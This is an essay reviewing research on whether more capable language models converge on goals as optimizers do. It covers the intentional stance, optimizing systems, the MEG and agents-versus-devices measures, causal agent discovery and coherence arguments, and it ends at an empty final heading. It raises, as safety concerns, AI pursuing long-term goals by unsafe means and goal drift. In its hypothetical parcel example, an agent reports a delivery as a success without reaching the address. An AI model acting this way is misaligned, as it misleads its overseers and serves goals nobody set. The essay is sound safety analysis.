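# Goal-directedness in large language models: do more capable models converge on goals as optimizers do?

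## What goal-directedness and convergence mean

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to use its abilities and resources to reach a goal. Philosophers and biologists have long applied the idea to people, animals and simple machines, and AI researchers now apply it to large language models.

A large language model is a mathematical function, usually with billions of adjustable coefficients. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that the model itself does only this, and that a separate process draws tokens from those probabilities to form coherent output. It is not obvious where goals fit into this description.

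They look more natural once the model becomes an agent, which acts over many steps through tools and sees the results. The software that turns a model into an agent is called its scaffold. It includes a control loop and the tools, and often a memory and a rule for retrying after a failure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used little more than the loop. The model reasons in text and writes a command such as "measure a" or "stack a on b", a simulated world of blocks returns the new state, and the model reasons again.

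As models improve, they can handle more kinds of situations. They might also increasingly steer those situations to the same outcomes despite obstacles, as an optimizer does, or they might only get better at doing what each situation suggests. A system's target set is the set of outcomes it tends toward, and convergence means reaching the same target set from different starting points, in different contexts and after disturbances. Whether convergence increases with capability matters for safety. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI that pursues a long-term goal by unethical or unsafe means.

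### When a goal helps to predict

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposed a way to decide whether a system has goals without first looking inside it. He starts from the different ways of predicting what a thing will do. One could predict an alarm clock from its physics, but it is far easier to assume that it works as designed and will ring at the set time. Dennett calls this the design stance, and it fails if, for example, someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium. With a chess computer or a person, predicting from the design is usually impractical too. The predictor then takes the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to desire, and predicting that it will act on those desires in light of those beliefs. If this strategy reliably predicts a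 large amount of a system's behaviour, Dennett holds that the system has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

An obvious worry is that everything counts as goal-directed. Even a lectern behaves exactly as it would if its only desire were to stay where it is. Dennett replies that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict its behavior, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the desire to match. Anyone who reads a log of a language model's actions and then names a goal those actions would have served risks making the same mistake.

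For Dennett, an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is a matter of fact, so he also rejects the view that goals exist only for the observer. He imagines Martian physicists who can compute every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

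Rajcic and Søgaard disagree. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects the fit between the system and the formal model that someone chose for it. Part of their argument is that a goal can be described at different levels of granularity. When a mouse runs to the cheese, one run in one maze cannot show whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This seems right, and it is a strong objection to inferring a goal from a single task. It is a weaker objection to comparing hypotheses across situations, since a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants food will behave differently when the maze holds bread. For a language model, a useful test would be a situation where "it is pursuing this goal" and "it is continuing the pattern in its context" predict different behaviour.

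### Optimizing systems

The intentional stance leaves open what a system with a goal does to the world. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any starting point in a wide set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set within it, and that keeps doing so despite perturbations that leave it inside the basin. One review posted beneath the essay correctly notes that the condition about perturbations is logically redundant, since a system still in the basin still tends toward the target. Perturbations are still the practical way to find out how far the basin extends.

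Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the function (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the later steps can correct the error and reach the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. Flint says that the basin, the set of guesses from which the program reaches this answer, includes every number the computer can represent. This is incorrect because the function has a second minimum, and a guess of −1 settles on minus the square root of two. Perturbations that look alike can therefore have quite different effects, since a system may recover from one but settle in a different state after another.

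Many systems do not meet the definition. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are bouncing around the table, they all come to rest in a different arrangement. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a water molecule outside the bottle does not tend to go back in, and the target set is no smaller than the set of starting points.

Flint applies the definition to the whole system, including its surroundings, without assuming that one part of it does the optimizing. For a language-model agent, the system is the model, its scaffold and the environment together. If the scaffold reruns a failing program until it passes its tests, some of the robustness comes from the scaffold. The same review criticizes the definition for omitting what is distinctive about agents, which is that they can steer a whole class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one they are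 in. This addition is useful for the question of convergence because language models are constantly used in new contexts.

### The ball, the thermostat and the blocked road

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom, even if something knocks it sideways on the way down. If there is a fence across the slope, the ball stops at the fence and stays there.

A thermostat does better than the ball in one respect, because it responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the set one, while the ball responds only to the slope under it. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls, the thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer and, if the boiler is strong enough, the room warms up again. But the thermostat can heat the room only through the boiler. If the fuel is cut off, it keeps signalling the boiler to run, even with an unused electric heater in the corner.

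Now suppose an agent is told to deliver a parcel to a certain address by noon. The usual road is closed, so the agent checks a map and takes the road along the river. That road is flooded, so the agent hands the parcel to a courier who goes by train. These actions have little in common except that they are all attempts to get the parcel to the address. Someone who knew the address could have predicted where the parcel would end up, even though nobody could have predicted these actions from the agent's habits alone.

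The psychologist William James, in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, made the same contrast between iron filings attracted to a magnet and Romeo attracted to Juliet. A card placed in between stops the filings from reaching the magnet, but Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet because "with the lover it is the end which is fixed".

These differences are of degree. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, names two features that make a system look goal-directed: persistence, which is returning to a course after an error, and plasticity, which is finding the same course from different starting points. He counts thermostats, torpedoes and animals looking for food among such systems. Dennett describes how one might add to a thermostat step by step, giving it the ability to see occupants shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the power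 to choose a fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives it another route to a warm room. The parcel agent differs from the plain thermostat in the range of obstacles it can get past, and an experimenter can vary that range.

### Capability and the use of it

Goal-directedness is how much of its capability a model uses in pursuit of a goal, where capability means what the model can do when a task requires only that one skill. Suppose an agent is told to deliver a parcel and the parcel never arrives. The agent may have been unable to read a map, or it may have been able to read one but not done so. Only the second case shows a lack of goal-directedness.

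Everitt and colleagues showed that a model can have an ability and still not fully use it toward a goal. They asked models from 2023 to early 2025 to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, and the models were reasonably good at it when this was the whole task. When the estimate was a first step toward building towers, every model took fewer measurements per block. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went ahead with one measurement each and built a poor tower.

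Some researchers include competence in their definition of goal-directedness. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an interim research report, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) defined it as the ability to steer the world toward a particular outcome, which combines an intention with the competence to carry it out. They reasoned that an incompetent agent with bad goals does little harm. This definition is sensible for estimating danger, but it complicates the question of convergence because it makes more capable models more goal-directed almost by definition. In their simulated business game, OpenAI's GPT-4o earned more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. One main reason was that GPT-3.5 Turbo kept breaking the budget limits. It made more than five errors per run in its tool calls and spending, against fewer than one for GPT-4o. The higher earnings are therefore little evidence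 that the newer model was more intent on profit. To separate intention from competence, researchers need to estimate what each model could have achieved with full use of its abilities, and they have built formal measures around that idea.

Goals also differ in where they come from. An assigned goal is stated in the model's instructions, as profit was in the business game. An unassigned goal is one the model appears to pursue without being instructed to. GPT-4o did poorly in the game when the most profitable options were illegal or went against company values, and Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn suggest that its training to be harmless was the reason. This counts as a failure when scored against the assigned goal, but the model could equally have been steadily pursuing another goal, or refusing certain requests out of habit with no goal behind it. Everitt and colleagues say that they measured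 only goals stated in the prompt, and that training to keep answers short, for example, could conflict with careful measurement. High scores on assigned goals therefore don't show whether a model has goals of its own.

### Three meanings of "over time"

Converging on a goal over time can mean that an agent keeps steering toward its goal within one task. Everitt and colleagues tested something close to this with a tower of 15 blocks that collapses when it reaches a certain height. The agent may then rebuild or give up. Long tasks also carry a risk of goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from the assigned goal.

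It can also mean that the same model ends in the same target set across repeated runs and contexts. Repeating an identical prompt is already a test, because random sampling lets the model act differently each time. Changing the context is a harder test. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. They then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped start and goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. This is plasticity in McShea's sense, but only a mild form, because the model could see the entire grid from the start and no new wall appeared in its path along the way.

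Finally, it can refer to successive generations of models, as in the comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o. Here it could mean that each new model holds more firmly to its own target set, or that models from different developers come to share one. Either could happen without the other.

Evidence about one of these meanings does not carry over to the others. A model could persistently pursue whatever goal a conversation gives it, then take up an unrelated goal in the next. It would do very well within tasks but show no convergence across contexts on any goal of its own, and this could remain true even if its successors became more persistent every year. Capability brings convergence only if each generation of models steers more strongly than the last toward the same outcomes across contexts.

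### Changing the route or changing the destination

Sensitivity to context makes this hard to judge in language models. A capable optimizer responds to its circumstances, as the parcel agent had to notice the closure to find the river road. We would therefore expect flexible behaviour if models were becoming optimizers, but also if they were becoming better at following whatever text is in front of them. In the second case, the goal may change along with the means.

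Suppose the parcel agent reads a notice that the bridge has closed and that parcels for the east side are going to the depot. An agent that optimizes for delivery to the address will use the depot only if somebody there can forward the parcel in time. An agent that follows its context may leave the parcel at the depot and report success. Both have adapted to the notice, and an observer could not tell them apart for the first half of the journey. The model receives facts about the route and words that might replace the destination in the same form, as text.

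A system can change its goal and still be an optimizer. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target set and leaves it as robust as before. His example is a robot that keeps a ball at the bottom of a valley. Flipping one sign in its code makes it move the ball to the highest point instead, just as robustly. A new instruction can likewise change a language-model agent's goal, and the developer intends the agent to follow it. A change of goal would count against convergence if nobody asked for it and an incidental feature of the context caused it.

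Arghal and colleagues tested a small example of such a feature by putting a key in a grid that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Yet it reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, so the key mostly affected its route rather than whether it arrived. In another grid, with two equally short paths, the success rate was 71.4% with a key on one path and 75.5% without it. With about a hundred pairs of runs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

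An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent has kept its goal has to specify which outcomes belong to the target set before disturbing the agent, and has to make that set small enough for the agent to miss. Otherwise, a defender of convergence can always describe the goal more broadly, for example by saying that the model that left the parcel at the depot had a fixed goal of doing whatever its context suggested. This is the granularity problem of Rajcic and Søgaard, because under a broad enough description no behaviour could count as a change of goal. Dennett's lectern and Flint's bottle cap show that a goal that fits every outcome cannot be used to predict any of them, and that a target set has to be smaller than the basin.

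## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

If a goal is worth attributing to a system only when it helps predict what the system does, then we can measure goal-directedness by how well the goal predicts behaviour. Several research groups have turned this idea into formulas. The formulas differ in what they compare the goal against, and in whether they use only observations of the system or also interventions on it.

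### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that maps what the system has sensed and done directly to its next action. An agent explanation names a goal and derives the actions from it. One example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

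The comparison uses Bayes' rule. The researcher lists the possible devices and the possible goals and gives each a prior weight. She then calculates how probable the observed actions are under each device and takes the weighted average of these probabilities, *D*. She calculates *A* in the same way for the goals, assuming that a system with a given goal usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it and sometimes errs. If the two kinds of explanation were equally likely before the actions were observed, the probability that the system is an agent is *A*/(*A* + *D*).

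Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. The possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. The method gave a random walk a 92% probability of being a device, but this means little because neither explanation predicted the walk well and the method allows no third option.

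In the run most relevant to convergence, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned toward another before reaching it. With one fixed goal per run, the agent model predicted this worse than the device model did (negative log-likelihoods of 92.1 and 64.5, where lower is better). When the researchers allowed the goal to change during the run, the agent model's figure fell to 30.3, and the probability that the triangle was an agent was close to 1. A high probability of being an agent is therefore no evidence that a system keeps its goal. A language model that took up a new goal in every conversation could also have a high probability of being an agent.

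This method is difficult to apply to a language model because someone would have to write down the devices. The obvious device explanation is that the model continues its text plausibly, but the only good formula for plausible continuation is another language model. If the list leaves this explanation out, the remaining devices explain the model's behaviour poorly, and the model will look like an agent by default. A very rich list causes the opposite problem. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the devices include every computable program, one of them is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount. Penalizing devices for computing time restores much of the contrast between agents and devices, but the result then depends on the penalty.

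### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The probability that something is an agent also doesn't measure how goal-directed it is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does.

The calculation starts with a set of decisions and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how well it meets the goal. The next step is to work out how a system pursuing this goal would act. Perfect pursuit would be a poor assumption, since a single mistake would refute it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that the situation allows. For each level they take the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. This is the maximum entropy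 policy, and it adds no assumptions beyond the level of success. From all these policies they keep the one that best predicts the system's real actions. The score is

MEG = max over π of the average of Σ [ln π(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where π is a maximum entropy policy, *a* is the action taken, *s* is what the system could observe, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum covers all the decisions, and the average is over the system's own behaviour.

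Suppose a system makes a single choice between two options, only one of which is useful for the goal, and picks the useful one 90% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also picks the useful option 90% of the time. The average log-probability of that policy's predictions is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for a coin flip. The difference is the system's score, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A system that always picks the useful option scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 0.19. Going from 90% to 100% raises the score almost as much as going from 50% to 90%.

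A system that picks the useful option only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because missing a goal that reliably is as unlikely to happen by chance as hitting it equally reliably. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative, which seems wise for practical use.

Because the formula adds up decisions, longer tasks allow higher scores. A system that picks the useful option 60% of the time in 100 independent choices scores 2.0 nats, more than a perfect system scores on a single choice. This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, since a slight bias over 100 choices is harder to attribute to chance than one correct choice. But anyone comparing a new model on long tasks with an old model on short ones should first divide each score by the maximum possible for its task, which gives 3% for the biased system and 100% for the perfect one.

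The score does not distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from a lack of capability, so Everitt and colleagues built another that adjusts for capability. The first score is also the same for a system that errs at random in a tenth of its runs and one that always errs in the same tenth of situations, but their error-incoherence differs.

The goal to test is often unknown. One can then specify a family of utility functions, calculate MEG for each and take the highest value. One can also specify only the outcome of interest, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and search all utility functions over that outcome. Rescaling the utilities does not change MEG, so a yes-or-no outcome has effectively three candidates: wanting it, wanting to avoid it and not caring.

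MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for tasks that consist of states, actions and known chances of moving from one state to the next. The algorithm for a known goal starts with a guess for β, a number that sets how strongly the predicted policy favours better actions. At zero the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the best possible policy. The algorithm works backwards from the last step to calculate the value of each action, then uses these values to calculate the policy for the current β. If the real system achieves more utility than this policy, the algorithm raises β, and if it achieves less, it lowers β. The search has only one peak to find, so it converges on the right value. In the 90% example, with utilities of 1 and −1, the right value is ln 3, or about 1.1. For an unknown goal, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the same loop also adjusts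 the network. The search may then stop at a lower peak, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

They tested both versions in a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. As they made the policy more random, both scores fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal region while keeping the policy optimal for it. The score for the known goal fell, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. In an example of the granularity problem, the score for the unknown goal stayed high because the optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at a narrower goal made up of only those squares.

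The choice of outcome needs even more care with language models. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the family of utility functions is rich enough, because some function in the family rewards exactly those actions. A language model's actions are the words it outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed it is toward its own text. The outcome has to be something outside the text, such as whether a file still exists at the end of the task.

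Their method also requires running other policies in the same environment to find out what degrees of success are possible. This is manageable when a model has two options, but not when it could write any paragraph. Comparing the model with chance also becomes uninformative, because random tokens are gibberish and the model would beat them mostly by writing well-formed commands. A usable test would have to group the model's possible outputs into a few options that matter for the goal.

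### Near-optimal for many sparse goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that takes less computation. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give a reward in only a few states. The measure does not identify a goal. Preferring sparse rewards excludes contrived goals that reward every move. It should also favour foresight, because a system has to plan several steps ahead to collect a rare reward.

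Nobody can go through all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier. They produce one set of policies by choosing actions at random and another by inventing sparse reward functions and solving for a near-optimal policy for each. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. If it gives a new policy a probability *p* of coming from the second set, the policy's goal-directedness is *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.9 means that optimizing a sparse reward is nine times as likely as random choice to produce the policy.

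In toy environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful clue to whether a policy had been optimized for a reward was whether it stayed in the same state forever. Optimized policies did this less often and kept more states within reach. But the classifiers could not reliably tell sparse rewards from dense ones, although sparsity was meant to indicate a far-sighted goal. In less structured environments, there was little to detect. Solving for 10,000 random reward functions produced nearly 10,000 different policies, and the most common one appeared at most three times.

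A test in a simulated taxi game went worse. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in policies covering 500 states, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the classifier's score, but the score stayed about the same, so the classifier had not learned to detect whether the taxi gets anywhere. Xu and Rivera count the test as a failure.

Sampling a language model's policies at random or solving for the best one is impractical. Xu and Rivera therefore fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token and others from only one or ten. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations could tell them apart, and it put copies fine-tuned on a second set of problems in the right order. This shows that the density of the training signal affects the activations. It is very weak evidence about goals, because the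 classifier did not use the models' behaviour and the test does not show that a copy trained on one token pursues any goal.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. The method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so someone using it could mistake a coincidence for a goal. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any device designed for it. The rock is not an agent under the causal definition, because it would do nothing different in a wider pipe, where the water could get past it.

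Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, so the mouse's best choice is to go right, which gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will set off to the left, while a mouse with a habit of going right will still set off to the right.

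A second intervention separates what the mouse wants from what is useful to it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the choices of a mouse that wants cheese stop depending on the ice. A mouse that wanted to be in the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adapting to the ice. MEG cannot make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate outcome, its MEG score for that outcome is at least as high as its score for the goal.

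A thermostat is not an agent under the causal definition, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had converted into a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained policies the same way, since training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is fixed.

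Language models fit this description less well. Their weights are usually frozen too, but a model that reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them can stop using the command in the same conversation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition for AI agents and calls it functional agency. The term refers to what a system does and implies nothing about experience.

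The test works only if the system knows about the change. A mouse can learn about the new ice by practising on it, but the easy way to inform a language model is to tell it, and the message may itself prompt the new action. If the prompt states that the left lever now opens the door and the model pulls that lever, it may be trying to open the door, or it may have picked the lever because the prompt mentioned it. The experimenter could let the model discover the change from its own failed attempts, but then a model that does not adapt may simply not have noticed the change.

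The proof that the method identifies the right agents and goals assumes that the agents respond optimally to every change, which is too much to expect of a language model. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, not a degree. Even so, it comes closest to a test of convergence, because it involves disturbing the system and observing the response.

### Does the score depend on the observer?

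Rajcic and Søgaard object that a score reflects the researcher's choice of formal model, and their objection applies to all these measures. They add that several goal attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Kenton and colleagues concede part of this, because what their method labels as a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, for example, the mouse's position becomes the goal.

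Some of the cases that Rajcic and Søgaard use against MEG are weaker than their general argument. In one, there is no cheese for the mouse to find. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are indistinguishable in both cases. But MEG is zero when a system cannot influence the outcome, and zero seems right here. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the missing cheese, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but it is only a reason to leave such tasks out of a test.

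Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese shows a more serious problem. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. The computation needed to solve this grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An experimenter can avoid the regress by scripting the second mouse's behaviour, which makes it part of the environment. But the score then holds only for that rival, and an agent that deals with people and other agents will meet many different rivals.

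Much of the objection no longer applies if the researcher fixes the goal before seeing the behaviour. Suppose the parcel agent makes 100 deliveries and can take each parcel to the address or to the depot. A notice names the address for the first 50 deliveries and the depot for the other 50, and in each half the agent goes where the notice points 90% of the time. On the first 50, "get the parcel to the address" and "go where the notice points" both score 0.37 nats, so an observer could believe either. Over all 100, the agent reaches the address exactly half the time, so the first goal scores zero while the second still scores 0.37. Two observers with opposite hunches would get the same scores if they had agreed on the goals, the options and the situations.

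They would also need the version of MEG that marks avoidance with a minus sign. On the 50 deliveries with a depot notice, the original version gives the address a score of 0.37 because the agent avoids it so reliably.

The score still depends on the choice of situations. If the notice had named the address in 90 deliveries out of 100, the address would have scored 0.22, and someone who tested only that goal might have accepted it. An unlisted goal could also predict the behaviour better than either of these two. Scores for fixed goals can therefore show that one stated goal predicts better than another in a stated set of situations, or that a newer model scores higher than an older one on the same set, but they cannot establish what an agent's goal is. They are enough for comparing generations of models, and Rajcic and Søgaard might not object to that use. They accept that such measures can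 be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations and study features such as persistence without assuming any goals. But measuring persistence requires specifying what the agent persists in doing, which involves much the same choice as specifying a goal.

The objection is strongest against searches for an unassigned goal, because they can fit a goal to whatever the model did. As a partial remedy, MacDermott and colleagues suggest checking whether the goal still predicts behaviour after the situation changes. A researcher could identify a candidate goal in one set of situations, then test how well the same goal predicts behaviour in situations the search didn't use.

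## The case that capability brings convergence on goals

Some AI safety researchers would expect newer models to do better on such a test than older ones. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the view that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

The strongest version of this view is that habit alone cannot solve hard, unfamiliar problems. An agent that solves them needs some outcome to aim for, and the more obstacles it can overcome, the less its surroundings determine where it ends up. Conflicting aims waste effort, so both the agent and its developers have a reason to remove them. Developers also want results, so they train agents to achieve them.

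### Circular preferences

The best-known argument for this view, which philosophers call the money pump argument, is about waste. Suppose an agent that books travel prefers Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Rome, and Rome to Lisbon, and will pay €1 to swap a ticket for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Rome and €100. It pays €1 each time to swap Rome for Madrid, Madrid for Lisbon, and Lisbon for Rome. It now has the ticket it started with and €97. Each trade was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, so a trader who keeps making the same offers can repeat the cycle 33 times, until the agent has €1 left.

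An agent that ranks the three cities consistently stops trading once it has its favourite. Avoiding circles is part of what John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern required in a well-known theorem about expected utility. An agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the option whose average utility, weighted by probability, is highest. They proved that an agent's choices fit this description exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

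- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** a small enough chance of something much better or much worse does not overturn a preference.

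Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces the use of this theorem in AI safety to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who claimed that the result was "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". If that were right, any agent that cannot lose money in this way would be an expected utility maximizer. The next step in the argument is that a very capable agent will not leave itself open to such losses. Rohin Shah criticizes the argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), but first explains that people should not expect to catch a much smarter agent making these mistakes, because "if we could notice these failures, so could the agent". He adds that the agent might leave a mistake alone if fixing it took more resources than it saved.

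It might also avoid the loss while keeping the circular preferences. Suppose the travel agent knows that it will get exactly these three offers. It can see that if it buys the Lisbon ticket, it will then pay to go back to Rome. Its choice at the second offer is therefore between Madrid with €99 and Rome with €97, so it keeps Madrid. In a 2022 book that Thornley discusses, Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps meant to exploit even agents that know every offer in advance. But an agent in the real world only has to avoid the pumps it meets, and a little foresight may be easier to develop than a new set of preferences.

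### Do the theorems require a goal?

Shah objects that maximizing expected utility rules out no behaviour, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions an agent takes. The same fact makes MEG uninformative about a model's own text. Shah's version of the function assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do after a given history and 0 to anything else. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, and neither can be exploited in any obvious way. Even *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply that looks for a closer link between the axioms and goals, accepts that this argument is technically sound.

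This is the same problem as Dennett's lectern, since Shah's utility function fits every action only because it was chosen after the fact. The problem also means that losing money is little proof of inconsistent preferences. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, when the customer wanted to spend a few days there.

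Grace accepts that every behaviour is compatible with some utility function, but she argues that coherence is still relevant. She argues that a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible, and that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent as well as on what it does. In one of her examples, an assistant bot buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the customer will come only in the evenings. The customer now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the bot likes agreeing to things. But if it actually works from preferences for better memberships and for saving money, it has lost something by its own standards and has a reason to change.

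Grace sees three ways such reasons could shape AI systems. The agent may reform itself, its makers may design or select more coherent agents, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She also expects the changes to lead toward ordinary goals. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. After the change it wants much the same things but wastes less, so it pushes harder toward them. Similarly, a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them.

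This seems right, but nobody knows how much convergence to expect from it. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. She also says that the arguments may not apply to a creature without anything like preferences, and suggests that what counts as a preference depends on something like a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is already a mild form of convergence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise says that there is some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness, given a minimal level of goal-directedness to begin with. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether they meet this condition.

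Another of her examples shows a bigger gap between coherence and convergence. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, and it has no obvious internal reason to change. Likewise, a language model could pursue one goal when users write formally and another when they write casually without violating an axiom. Pressure to change would have to come from outside. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have paid $2 more than they needed to, and the owner will want a different AI. That gives developers a reason to remove context-dependent goals, but it pushes the AI toward the owner's goals rather than toward a stable goal of its own.

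Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. He reviewed the results cited as coherence theorems and found that none of them states that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor can be guaranteed to lose, constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern such losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. In a later discussion, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), Thornley says that he and Shah agree on this last point.

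Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness axiom. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but it may well not. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It seems to expose the person to a money pump, because they might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. They can prevent this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This goes against none of their preferences, since they never preferred the egg to the album.

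The same policy would work less well for the travel agent. When the agent holds the Madrid ticket and €99, the policy requires it to refuse Lisbon with €98, because it has already turned down Rome with €100, which it prefers to Lisbon with €98. But it also prefers Lisbon with €98 to what it has now, so following the policy means acting against that preference. Thornley's proof that the policy never requires this assumes that strict preferences are transitive. The argument against circular preferences is therefore stronger than the argument for completeness.

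The gap matters for convergence because the owner of the egg can avoid every loss and still end up with either object, depending on what they had first and which offers they received. Removing waste therefore does not by itself produce a small target set. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and he replied that he was working on it. The challenge is fair, but a few important gaps in an AI's preferences would be enough to make it a counterexample.

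### Holding the end fixed

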